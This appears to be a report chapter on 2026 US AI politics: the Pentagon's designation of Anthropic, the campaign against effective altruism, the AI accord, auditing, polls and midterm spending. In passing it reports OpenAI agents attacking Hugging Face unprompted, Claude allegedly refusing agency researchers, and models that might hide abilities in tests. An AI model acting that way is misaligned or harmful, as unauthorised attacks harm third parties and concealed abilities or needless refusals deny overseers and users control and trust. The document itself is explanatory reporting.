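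Hegseth issued the formal decision on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company on one of the laws. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judge also found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

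On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government on the other law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains the reasoning. The majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. According to the government, Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and the company had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that soldiers might die if the model refused during a mission. The majority found this fear reasonable and held that the law doesn't require a supplier to have bad intentions. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought it does.

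The ruling could affect other companies too. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the majority gave weight to the fact that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send it updates. Most companies that sell AI models to the government could do the same.

Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Varona (2026) reported in October in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. They had served under presidents of both parties, although the best known, such as Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice, worked for Obama or Biden. Their main argument was that Hegseth announced his decision four days before he formally made it and found the reasons afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security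 Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. On 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no question of broad significance, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

Anthropic still supported some White House AI policy during these months. On 2 June Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary government review of the most capable models before their release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* notes that he had revoked Biden's compulsory reporting rules 17 months earlier. Anthropic called the order "an important step in strengthening America's leadership in AI", Fortune (2026) reported, and OpenAI and Google also praised it.

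### September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September. In a thread on X, he wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". According to Singer, he also said that researchers at Anthropic believed AI could kill everyone before the end of the decade. The Stanford Review counted 27 members of Congress who reposted the thread and put its views at 175 million. Coxon appeared on Fox News and MSNBC over the next two days. Amodei published his essay on slowing down that Saturday, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI quickly endorsed it.

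On Monday, 14 September, Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, "The robots will not be taking over" and "The whole thing is a hoax." On social media he compared fears about AI to "Russiagate" and to his own impeachments. The Pentagon's technology office then posted a picture of Trump saluting, with the words "Americanism, not Effective Altruism". Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs that office, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Sacks called the organisations behind it a "Doomer Industrial Complex". By Thursday, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) had described an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

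If Trump meant only that an AI takeover is very unlikely, most of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament agreed with him. But a hoax is a deliberate deception, and many of those who gave warnings had made sacrifices to do so. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google, and Coxon had given up a job at one of the most valuable companies in the world. The July break-ins were also real, and the companies responsible had disclosed them even though this did some damage to their reputations.

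The people calling for a slowdown wanted time for safety research, and they wanted the government to make every company slow down together. The White House wanted to avoid new rules and left the decision to the companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) quotes an official as saying that if the companies thought the situation was so dire, "they have every right, reason and ability to throttle their models". Each company can slow down on its own, but it would lose its place to a rival, and an agreement between companies to slow down might break antitrust law.

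Nolan and Forlini describe the campaign as a way to discredit a much broader public worry about AI before it leads to legislation. The timing fits their explanation, because the posts began just after the heads of the largest AI companies had agreed that development should slow down. Sam Altman and Elon Musk are harder to dismiss than a movement few voters had heard of. But officials such as Hegseth had attacked effective altruism months earlier, so some of the hostility existed before it was useful for this purpose.

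### The memo about "shrimp over families"

In the week of 21 September, a memo about effective altruism circulated inside the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy for Axios and reported in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that its author was a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work for the White House. AFP later called it "a White House memo", which is misleading if it suggests that the staff wrote it. Axios had the document, so its account of the authorship is better. Axios did not name the adviser or say whether anyone in the White House had asked for the memo.

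The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The memo also mentions abortion, veganism, civil rights for "digital minds" and Sam Bankman-Fried. In it, the adviser names Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the movement's network, and calls their family and financial ties "The Anthropic knot". Curi and Caputo note that the memo doesn't directly connect Amodei to the more provocative ideas.

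Each phrase in the memo exaggerates something true. Effective altruists do give equal weight to foreigners, and most of the money they donate to help people goes abroad because a donation saves far more lives in poor countries. Some of them do work on the welfare of shrimp, which farmers raise in enormous numbers. But respondents to the 2024 survey gave more of the movement's resources to people alive today than to animals, so they did not favor shrimp over families. The memo also overstates Amodei's role in the movement. He had early ties to it but founded neither GiveWell nor the Oxford groups.

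The memo gives more detail on why Trump's circle dislikes Anthropic. According to Curi and Caputo, officials regard its staff as liberals and Californians. Some officials had earlier advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump because "Dario's a little too weird" for the president.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, five days after the story about the memo, Amodei was at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls the formal text the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether the models follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Trump praised the executives for their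 "tremendous self-policing".

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and has four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it. He is a former Wall Street lawyer and headed the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term.
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission.
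- Emil Michael, whose office had posted the slogan against effective altruism.
- Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office, who according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm of the man who wrote *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*.

None of them has worked on AI safety. AFP's *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar* (2026) notes that Sacks and Huang continue to advise the president. Huang's company sells most of the chips that would go unsold in a slowdown. Trump told the force to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Safety groups could count as public interest groups, but he did not list researchers.

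The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. If that period started with Trump's announcement, the report would be due in early February 2027. *Who is Jay Clayton?* (Financial Express) quotes the task force's chairman as saying, "The risk of not being first is high." *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force had adopted its charter by 15 October.

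In November the administration also drew the government's own testers closer to the White House. The Commerce Department's testing centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, says that a White House office had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. This worried people who want the tests to be independent, because the White House has an interest in hearing that American models are safe to release.

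The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines they agreed. By 31 December each company will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will stop its models from getting into other computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 each will set minimum standards for these controls, and a committee of its board will meet to review whether it is keeping to the accord. Companies face no penalty for missing a deadline. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing an audit.

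### Who audits the companies

After the companies promised to hire outsiders, the dispute extended to which ones they should choose. Small non-profits such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce have most of the experience. Curi found that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing groups too close to the leading companies, and that critics had singled out people at METR for their links to effective altruism.

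Some of those links are personal. Ajeya Cotra helped write METR and Redwood Research's report on the Hugging Face attack. Her husband, Paul Christiano, later joined the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI. METR responded that he joined after the investigation had ended and that it takes no money from frontier companies. An accountant would still have to declare an interest like marriage to a director. Belief in effective altruism gives an investigator no such stake in a company's success. It might make her too ready to see danger, but readers can check her conclusions against the evidence she publishes.

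Large professional firms are the obvious alternative to the non-profit evaluators. *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products* (Kissin, 2025) reported that Deloitte, EY and PwC were preparing to sell checks on AI systems. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who founded a think tank on AI audits, said in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) that existing accounting and testing firms could do the work. The defence contractor Booz Allen already evaluates AI for its clients. Officials have shown distrust of the non-profits, but the accord allows either kind of evaluator, and the best-documented push for commercial firms comes from people who would sell the service.

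Two commercial auditors have asked for rules about who may perform audits. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai 2026), the head of a firm that sells AI audits calls the lack of such rules a giant loophole. The other auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that careful auditors need protection from careless ones who undercut them. Both would profit from a licence that their firms already qualify for, but the danger they describe is real, because a company that may choose and pay its own auditor can pick the least demanding one.

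Big firms also have conflicts of interest. In 2025 Deloitte agreed to give its 470,000 employees access to Claude, and PwC sells OpenAI's products to its own clients. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for advising it, and it missed or ignored the fraud that bankrupted Enron a year later. A shared interest in charitable causes such as malaria nets seems a minor conflict compared with such fees.

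The two groups also do different work. Accountants are good at ordinary audits, which check whether a company follows the procedures it has promised to follow. Finding out whether a model would hide its abilities during a test requires researchers who have studied that behaviour, and most of them work at the AI companies or the non-profits. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had never meant to claim to have audited anything.

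Nobody can yet do the second job reliably. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said that it is very difficult to infer much from test results about how a model will behave elsewhere. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, called the state of the field "a mess" and said that results get less accurate as systems get more complex.

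Evaluators also depend on the companies for access. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Either way, other employees may now hesitate to tell evaluators anything.

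### Safety measures without their advocates

The administration attacked the people who had asked for safety measures and then accepted weaker forms of several of them.

| Subject | What many safety advocates wanted | What the administration accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Compulsory, with power to block a release | A voluntary review |
| Outside checks | Evaluators with an employee's access, required by law | An auditor or evaluator that each company chooses |
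| Controls on misbehaving models | Standards that a regulator enforces | Standards that each company sets for itself |
| Pace of development | Limits on training or using new models | No limits |
| China | An agreement to slow down together | Talks about AI |

The advocates still have a limited role. Amodei, whom the memo had attacked, signed the accord along with everyone else, and a company may hire METR to fulfil it. But the movement's sympathisers have no place on the force that will judge whether the promises are enough.

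Effective altruism may also deserve less credit for the accord than the table suggests. Before signing, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to bring in outside evaluators. The July break-ins had given every company a commercial reason to show customers that its models were under control. The administration accepted the measures that companies were willing to take anyway and refused those that would have slowed them down.

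### Whether activists coordinated the slowdown campaign

The Stanford Review makes the most detailed case that effective altruists planned the events of the summer. It lists the following evidence:

- Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the employees' open letter in July. Guidelight's leaders had worked for or given money to groups with links to effective altruism, and donors close to the movement fund Encode.
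- Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, introduced a bill on an AI "kill switch" two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic ranks second among the contributors to his campaign committee.
- The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his thread. His account was less than a week old and had no followers.
- Three accounts reposted the thread within 15 minutes. One belonged to a lawyer at Encode and another to Daniel Kokotajlo.

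Coxon clearly planned his publicity, since a newspaper can't publish an interview before a resignation becomes public unless the person has arranged it. Somebody may well have told Encode's lawyer and Kokotajlo to look out for the thread, although they could also have read the interview and searched for his account. People who leave a company in protest often prepare this way because they get only one chance to attract attention.

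There is much less evidence for a plan that covered the whole summer. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without instructions from anyone, and OpenAI's staff traced the attack to them, so activists could not have arranged either event. The letter's organisers put their names to it, which people in a secret campaign would avoid. The article also counts distant acquaintance as a link. For example, it includes one of Guidelight's leaders partly because he once worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress.

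It also makes mistakes that favour its case. It describes the letter as a call for the government to slow AI down, when the signatories asked for the tools to do so if necessary. It names Jaan Tallinn as the leader of the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded but doesn't run. These errors are a reason to check the article's other claims, though they don't refute it.

A milder version of the charge is almost certainly true, because people who worry about AI know one another, share donors and tell one another their plans, as people in most political causes do. Officials who complain of coordination were running their own campaign that month, with shared slogans and a memo of talking points. The useful test is whether anyone misled the public about who was behind a message. The Stanford Review has shown connections that readers might want to know about, but it has not shown that anyone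 misled the public in this way.

### Whether the movement behaves like a cult

AFP reports that the New York Post called effective altruism a "wacky cult" and that the Daily Caller wrote of "The AI Doomsday Cartel". Critics on the left have made a similar complaint. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (2026) says that Eliezer Yudkowsky has a messianic view of himself and that his 600,000-word Harry Potter story draws new people into the movement. It also argues that effective altruists tend to defer to a chosen elite.

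Sociologists trying to identify a cult usually look for a leader whom members obey, isolation from outsiders and heavy penalties for leaving. Effective altruism has no leader. Its members publish long criticisms of one another on a public forum, and they disagree about whether AI, poverty or animals should come first. Daniel Colson and others have dropped the label without any known penalty. But people do live, work and marry within small circles in San Francisco and Oxford, which makes it harder to disagree with friends who may also be employers or donors, a weakness effective altruists share with many professions.

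The accusation fits some fringe groups better. American prosecutors have charged several people from the Zizians, a small group that broke away from the rationalist community, with murder. Other rationalists had warned people against the group years before the killings. The killings are evidence that an intense interest in AI and ethics can attract unstable people, but they are little evidence about the thousands who go to conferences and give a tenth of their income to charity.

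### Foreigners, citizens and the lead over China

A source close to the administration told Curi and Caputo that Amodei embodied a "globalist approach to innovation" opposed to America First. This is a partly fair description of the movement's ethics. Singer's principle takes no account of nationality, so a nationalist who thinks a government should put its own citizens first will reject it. But a private donor who pays for bednets isn't making policy for the United States, and the principle leaves open what a government owes its own citizens.

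The label "globalist", which Trump's allies apply to Amodei, is misleading in AI policy. Trump has been more of a globalist than Amodei on trade in AI hardware. He agreed to let Nvidia sell hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to China, while Amodei has asked for tighter limits on chip exports there.

Officials also say that the movement would give China the lead. According to Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026), the argument is that if American technological primacy is a matter of national security, any slowdown is a strategic danger, whatever the reason. This argument is strong against proposals for the United States to stop alone, but weaker against Amodei's plan, which combines a slowdown among democracies with measures to hold China back. It doesn't apply to audits or incident reports, which take little time.

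The administration's actions make the argument harder to accept at face value. The former officials who supported Anthropic in court warned that, because of the ban, the government could lose access to some of the best American models while it competes with China. Their example was Claude Mythos, which is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software and which the Pentagon still wanted to use. The Pentagon can answer that a model that might refuse an order is worse than a slightly weaker one that won't. But that argument is about who controls the model, and a government worried above all about China would have tried harder to settle the dispute.

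### Replies from the movement and criticism from the left

Singer wrote that he first took the Pentagon's post for satire. He asked how an administration that had created a Department of Government Efficiency could object to effectiveness, then listed what donors had achieved. GiveWell says that people have given more than $2.6 billion to the charities it recommends and estimates that this will save over 340,000 lives, or about one for every $7,600. This record is a good answer to the memo's picture of the movement, but it doesn't address the administration's complaint about AI, because saving lives through charity doesn't show that effective altruists are right about superintelligence.

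Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, took a softer line with AFP. "Our ideas are just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes", he said, adding that the movement could explain itself better. He thought it was false to equate effective altruism with AI safety, because global health has received much more of the money for years. He saw the attention as an opportunity and pointed to attendance at an October conference in New York, which came after several difficult years for the movement following the collapse of FTX.

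Critics on the left object that effective altruism suits the rich. The New Republic argues that it gives billionaires a moral excuse to gather wealth and power, as long as they promise to do good with them later. Its main example is a programme that costs $10,000 a week and helps former prisoners find work. It says an effective altruist might condemn the programme because the same money could buy enough bednets to save up to eight lives. That figure counts only the price of the nets, at the lowest price in the range. At the movement's own estimate of $5,500 per life, the money would save about two. The comparison is still uncomfortable, and Singer has made similar ones, such as one between training a guide dog for a blind American and preventing blindness in poor countries.

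The magazine also says Bankman-Fried planned to buy the island nation of Nauru as a refuge for effective altruists. The lawsuit that revealed the plan attributed it to a memo between his brother and an officer of the FTX Foundation. The plan was still strange, but there is no sign that the wider movement supported it.

Some Democrats in the technology industry are as hostile to effective altruism as the White House is. One donor who has invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and "dangerous". The Economist praised the movement's record but distrusted its calculations about the far future.

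Nobody has the authority to answer these critics on behalf of effective altruism, or to expel a member, disown a bad argument or promise the government anything in its name. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, told AFP that he was glad the movement has no leader, although it means that "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Officials have treated Amodei as the movement's representative, although he says he doesn't belong to it.

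## Elections and public opinion on AI risk

In September 2026 most Americans told pollsters that they feared AI to some degree, though Trump's officials described this fear as the creed of a small movement. But Americans ranked AI well below the cost of living and the war in Iran. Many critics of the AI industry won in November's midterm elections, though they had talked more about data centres, electricity bills and rich donors than about losing control of AI.

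### How many people share the fear

The most quoted figure comes from a Politico poll, reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), which questioned 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September. Sixty-three percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. That total includes 17 percent who thought it almost certainly would, 20 percent who saw a significant risk and 26 percent who saw a moderate one. The total was about 60 percent among Trump's 2024 voters and about 70 percent among Kamala Harris's.

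The interviews began the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, so the answers may partly reflect a few days of alarming news. "Moderate risk" is also vague, since one person might use it for a 1 percent chance and another for 30 percent. The 17 percent who thought destruction was nearly certain were far more pessimistic than Ord or Carlsmith, and closer to Yudkowsky.

In other polls, the share of respondents who expressed concern about AI causing human extinction ranged from a third to three quarters, depending on the question. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 33 percent saw a "high risk" of human extinction. More saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computers (73 percent) or eliminate many jobs (65 percent). In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial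 Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 percent were concerned about a threat to human survival, though people can be concerned about something they think is unlikely. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others.

In Politico's poll, 48 percent of respondents wanted to pause AI development and 31 percent wanted to continue. Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, a Turkish report on the poll, shows that the pause option also described AI as already good enough, which may have attracted people who are just tired of new products. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In October, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported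 an AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent said AI was developing too fast. Public opinion therefore seems closer to Amodei's plan than to a permanent ban.

These polls covered AI and the people who make it, so they don't measure what voters think of effective altruism or whether they have heard of it. Nolan and Forlini suggested that hostility to AI had grown since the administration began attacking the movement, and cited the 63 percent. But Politico's pollster finished its interviews one day after Trump called the danger a hoax, too soon to measure any reaction. In the same poll, about half of respondents thought AI executives who warn of extinction believed their own warnings, while 26 percent called the warnings marketing.

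### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that 44 percent of registered voters called AI very important to their vote. That placed it eleventh of the sixteen issues they rated, just behind gun policy, while the economy came first with 84 percent. The share for AI was 54 percent among supporters of Democratic candidates and 34 percent among supporters of Republican candidates. In an AP-NORC poll covered in National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*, about four in ten voters said new AI laws should be a high priority for the next Congress, compared with eight in ten for lower living costs.

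AI seemed to matter more to voters in the exit polls. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that NBC found 23 percent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. Other accounts say the question was about "AI and data centers" together. Under either wording, voters afraid of extinction and voters angry about power bills could give the same answer, and each voter could call several issues major.

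Two organisations that want AI to matter to voters were cautious about attributing this result to it. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85*, a newsletter, acknowledges that more voters cited corruption, the cost of living, the Iran war and immigration enforcement than AI. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth largest cause of the vote against Republicans. The president's party also usually loses seats in midterms, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes.

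### Two networks of political money

American law lets "super PACs" raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI investors and executives launched one called Leading the Future in August 2025. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) explains that its founders copied the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC spent heavily against the industry's critics in 2024 and supported friendly candidates in both parties. Leading the Future has one affiliate for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. The group wants a single national AI law with light requirements.

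Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), which draws on Federal Election Commission records, puts the network's funds at $125 million, from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. HR NEWS says that total is the network's own figure and that the main committee's filing showed $50.3 million. Some of the difference may have gone to affiliates, which include a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

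Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First Action to oppose it. The group had raised $80 million by the autumn, half of it from Anthropic. It favours stricter regulation, an aim that people who aren't effective altruists can share. There is more direct evidence that people in the movement's circle gave to particular candidates. Hashim's *The AI midterms have already begun* describes long posts on LessWrong urging readers to donate to Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53. Many commenters said they had given each man the maximum of $7,000. In an earlier race, in 2022, the effective altruist Carrick Flynn lost a congressional primary in Oregon despite more than $10 million from a committee that Sam Bankman-Fried funded.

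The side that wanted AI regulation spent more on the midterms than its opponents. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), a Bloomberg report, gives over $63 million for Public First, by the group's own count, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. The Israeli site ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026) relays lower totals from a Politico investigation, $44.4 million for the side that wanted regulation and $27.9 million for its opponents. Elon Musk spent far more on the elections than either side, over $445 million, mostly to help Republicans.

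### The Bores primary

Leading the Future chose Bores as its first big target when he ran for an open House seat in Manhattan. Think Big spent about $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. He lost the Democratic primary in June.

The result shows that a well-funded supporter of AI regulation can lose, but not that voters rejected regulation. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Bores's rival, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, so voters who wanted strict rules did not have to choose Bores. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of Encode AI, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash lifted him to within a few thousand votes of winning. That may be true, but Bores also had $15 million of outside help,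 and Calvin's organisation supported him.

The race also hurt Leading the Future. Brockman withdrew a second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again.

### What the money achieved in November

According to 80,000 Hours, Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. The table shows some of the races where the AI committees spent money, using figures from NDTV Profit, *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) and UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

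| Candidate | Money from AI committees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham, Republican, Senate, South Carolina | $4.8 million in support from American Mission and a linked committee | Lost |
| Aaron Flint, Republican, House, Montana | Over $500,000 in support from American Mission; over $1 million against from Guardrails Alliance, a newer group that favours regulation | Lost |
| Jimmy Gomez, Democrat, House, California | Over $1 million against from Guardrails Alliance | Lost |
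| Scott Wiener, Democrat, House, California | $3 million from Public First to a committee supporting him | Won |
| Valerie Foushee, Democrat, House, North Carolina | Over $1.6 million in support from Public First, in the primary | Won |
| Jared Moskowitz, Democrat, House, Florida | Over $300,000 in support from Leading the Future, in the primary | Won |

Of Leading the Future's 48 candidates, 41 won, compared with ten of Public First's 17. Leading the Future has the better record because it mostly chose safe seats. Its candidates in competitive races mostly lost, according to WIRED reporting cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter highlights Tomorrow Together, a committee that won all six races it entered. Public First's record is a fairer guide to how candidates with this kind of support did, but it can't show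 that the money helped, because Democrats won almost everywhere that year.

Both networks spent mainly on primaries, where few people vote and many don't know the candidates. Only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general elections, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited in HR NEWS. Donors who back safe candidates are buying goodwill, which doesn't always last. Leading the Future spent over $2 million backing Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

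Some Republican strategists blamed the party's message on AI. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that "'beat China' did not resonate at all" in places where the party needed it to. This is one lobbyist's impression, and other evidence is less clear. A New York Times and Siena poll of 1,503 likely voters in early September found that 61 percent opposed building data centres for AI, yet respondents trusted Republicans over Democrats on the issue by 42 to 40 percent (TechRadar, *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US*, 2026).

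### The votes on data centres

Voters were much clearer about data centres. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 local measures in ten states on 3 November, 40 of which favoured new limits or requirements. The Center for AI Safety gives 44 out of 45, and Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, cites a Ballotpedia count of 46 out of 47 for the whole year. The totals differ because the trackers include different measures and dates, but in each count the industry won only once, in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for large industrial projects.

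None of the ten states in The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) voted to ban data centres, although a headline in the article says they all did. The votes were local, and the article counts at least six places that chose an outright ban. Maine towns passed 180-day pauses. A Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Several Ohio towns set a limit of 25 megawatts. One was Sunbury, where the vote blocked a $2 billion Amazon project, according to Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*.

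Twenty-one of the successful measures were in Ohio, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). In *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, Slade, Stockton and colleagues count about 266,000 votes on local measures, 77 percent of them for restrictions. Those votes came from a tiny share of the more than 100 million people who vote in a midterm, often in places that already faced a proposed project. But national polls found similar opposition. In NBC's exit poll, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans would too.

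Public opposition to data centers has little to do with extinction. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports on an August survey that asked 1,000 adults to explain their views in their own words. Twenty-eight percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent noise and other effects on daily life, and 10 percent utility bills. Thirteen percent expressed a general distrust of AI and its makers, the answer closest to the concerns of effective altruists.

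### An uneasy coalition

Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon headlined the Pro-Human Assembly, a forum in Washington, on 15 September (Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*). Sanders complained that a handful of the world's richest people make virtually all the decisions about AI. Many effective altruists would agree. Davidson and his co-authors, for example, warned that AI could let a small group seize power. The Sanders, Bannon and effective altruist camps all want binding rules for AI companies, and none trusts the companies to police themselves.

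Effective altruists and progressives disagree about which companies and people to trust with power. An effective altruist who wants careful developers to stay ahead may see Anthropic as part of the solution. Many progressives see it as another company whose rich owners are trying to buy influence, and its money has already been used against one of their candidates, Nida Allam, who lost her primary to Foushee, whom Public First supported. Colin McGlynn of the progressive group Demand Progress Action said in The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* that he would prefer no AI super PACs at all, but was glad that some of the money favoured regulation.

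Republican senators such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have pressed for action on AI. Right-wing populists can share effective altruists' fear of superintelligence and distrust of AI companies while rejecting their view that foreigners' welfare matters as much as Americans'. This disagreement could matter a great deal for a treaty with China, though it matters little for a law requiring AI audits.

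Limits on data centres divide the coalition further, because local limits do little to reduce the risk of losing control of AI. The Center for AI Safety argues that companies will build in other states or countries, and that better algorithms can improve models without more computing power. The limits also leave room for large training runs. A 25-megawatt centre can run about 18,000 H100 chips if each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. At the rate assumed earlier, those chips would perform 10²⁶ operations in just over five months, enough to train a model that SB 53 covers.

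Local bans could make matters worse for someone who wants careful American companies to lead. Cato notes that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia, where American regulators would have less control. National Law Review adds that limits on new sites make existing ones more valuable, which helps companies that already have them.

Campaigners for AI safety nonetheless gained from the anger. According to ynet, they turned an abstract fear of extinction into everyday concerns such as jobs, children's safety online and data centres. In this election cycle, 659 Democratic advertisements mentioned data centres, up from none between 2020 and 2024. People who worry about extinction can also sincerely care about electricity bills. But a politician elected on a promise of cheaper electricity can keep it without regulating AI models.

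The new Congress could still pass some safety measures. With every Democrat in favour, a bill would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives to override a Trump veto. 80,000 Hours thinks that protection against model theft, tighter chip controls and perhaps incident reporting could attract that much support. These measures would do more to reduce catastrophic risk than a local building ban, but few of the people who voted against data centres were asking for them.
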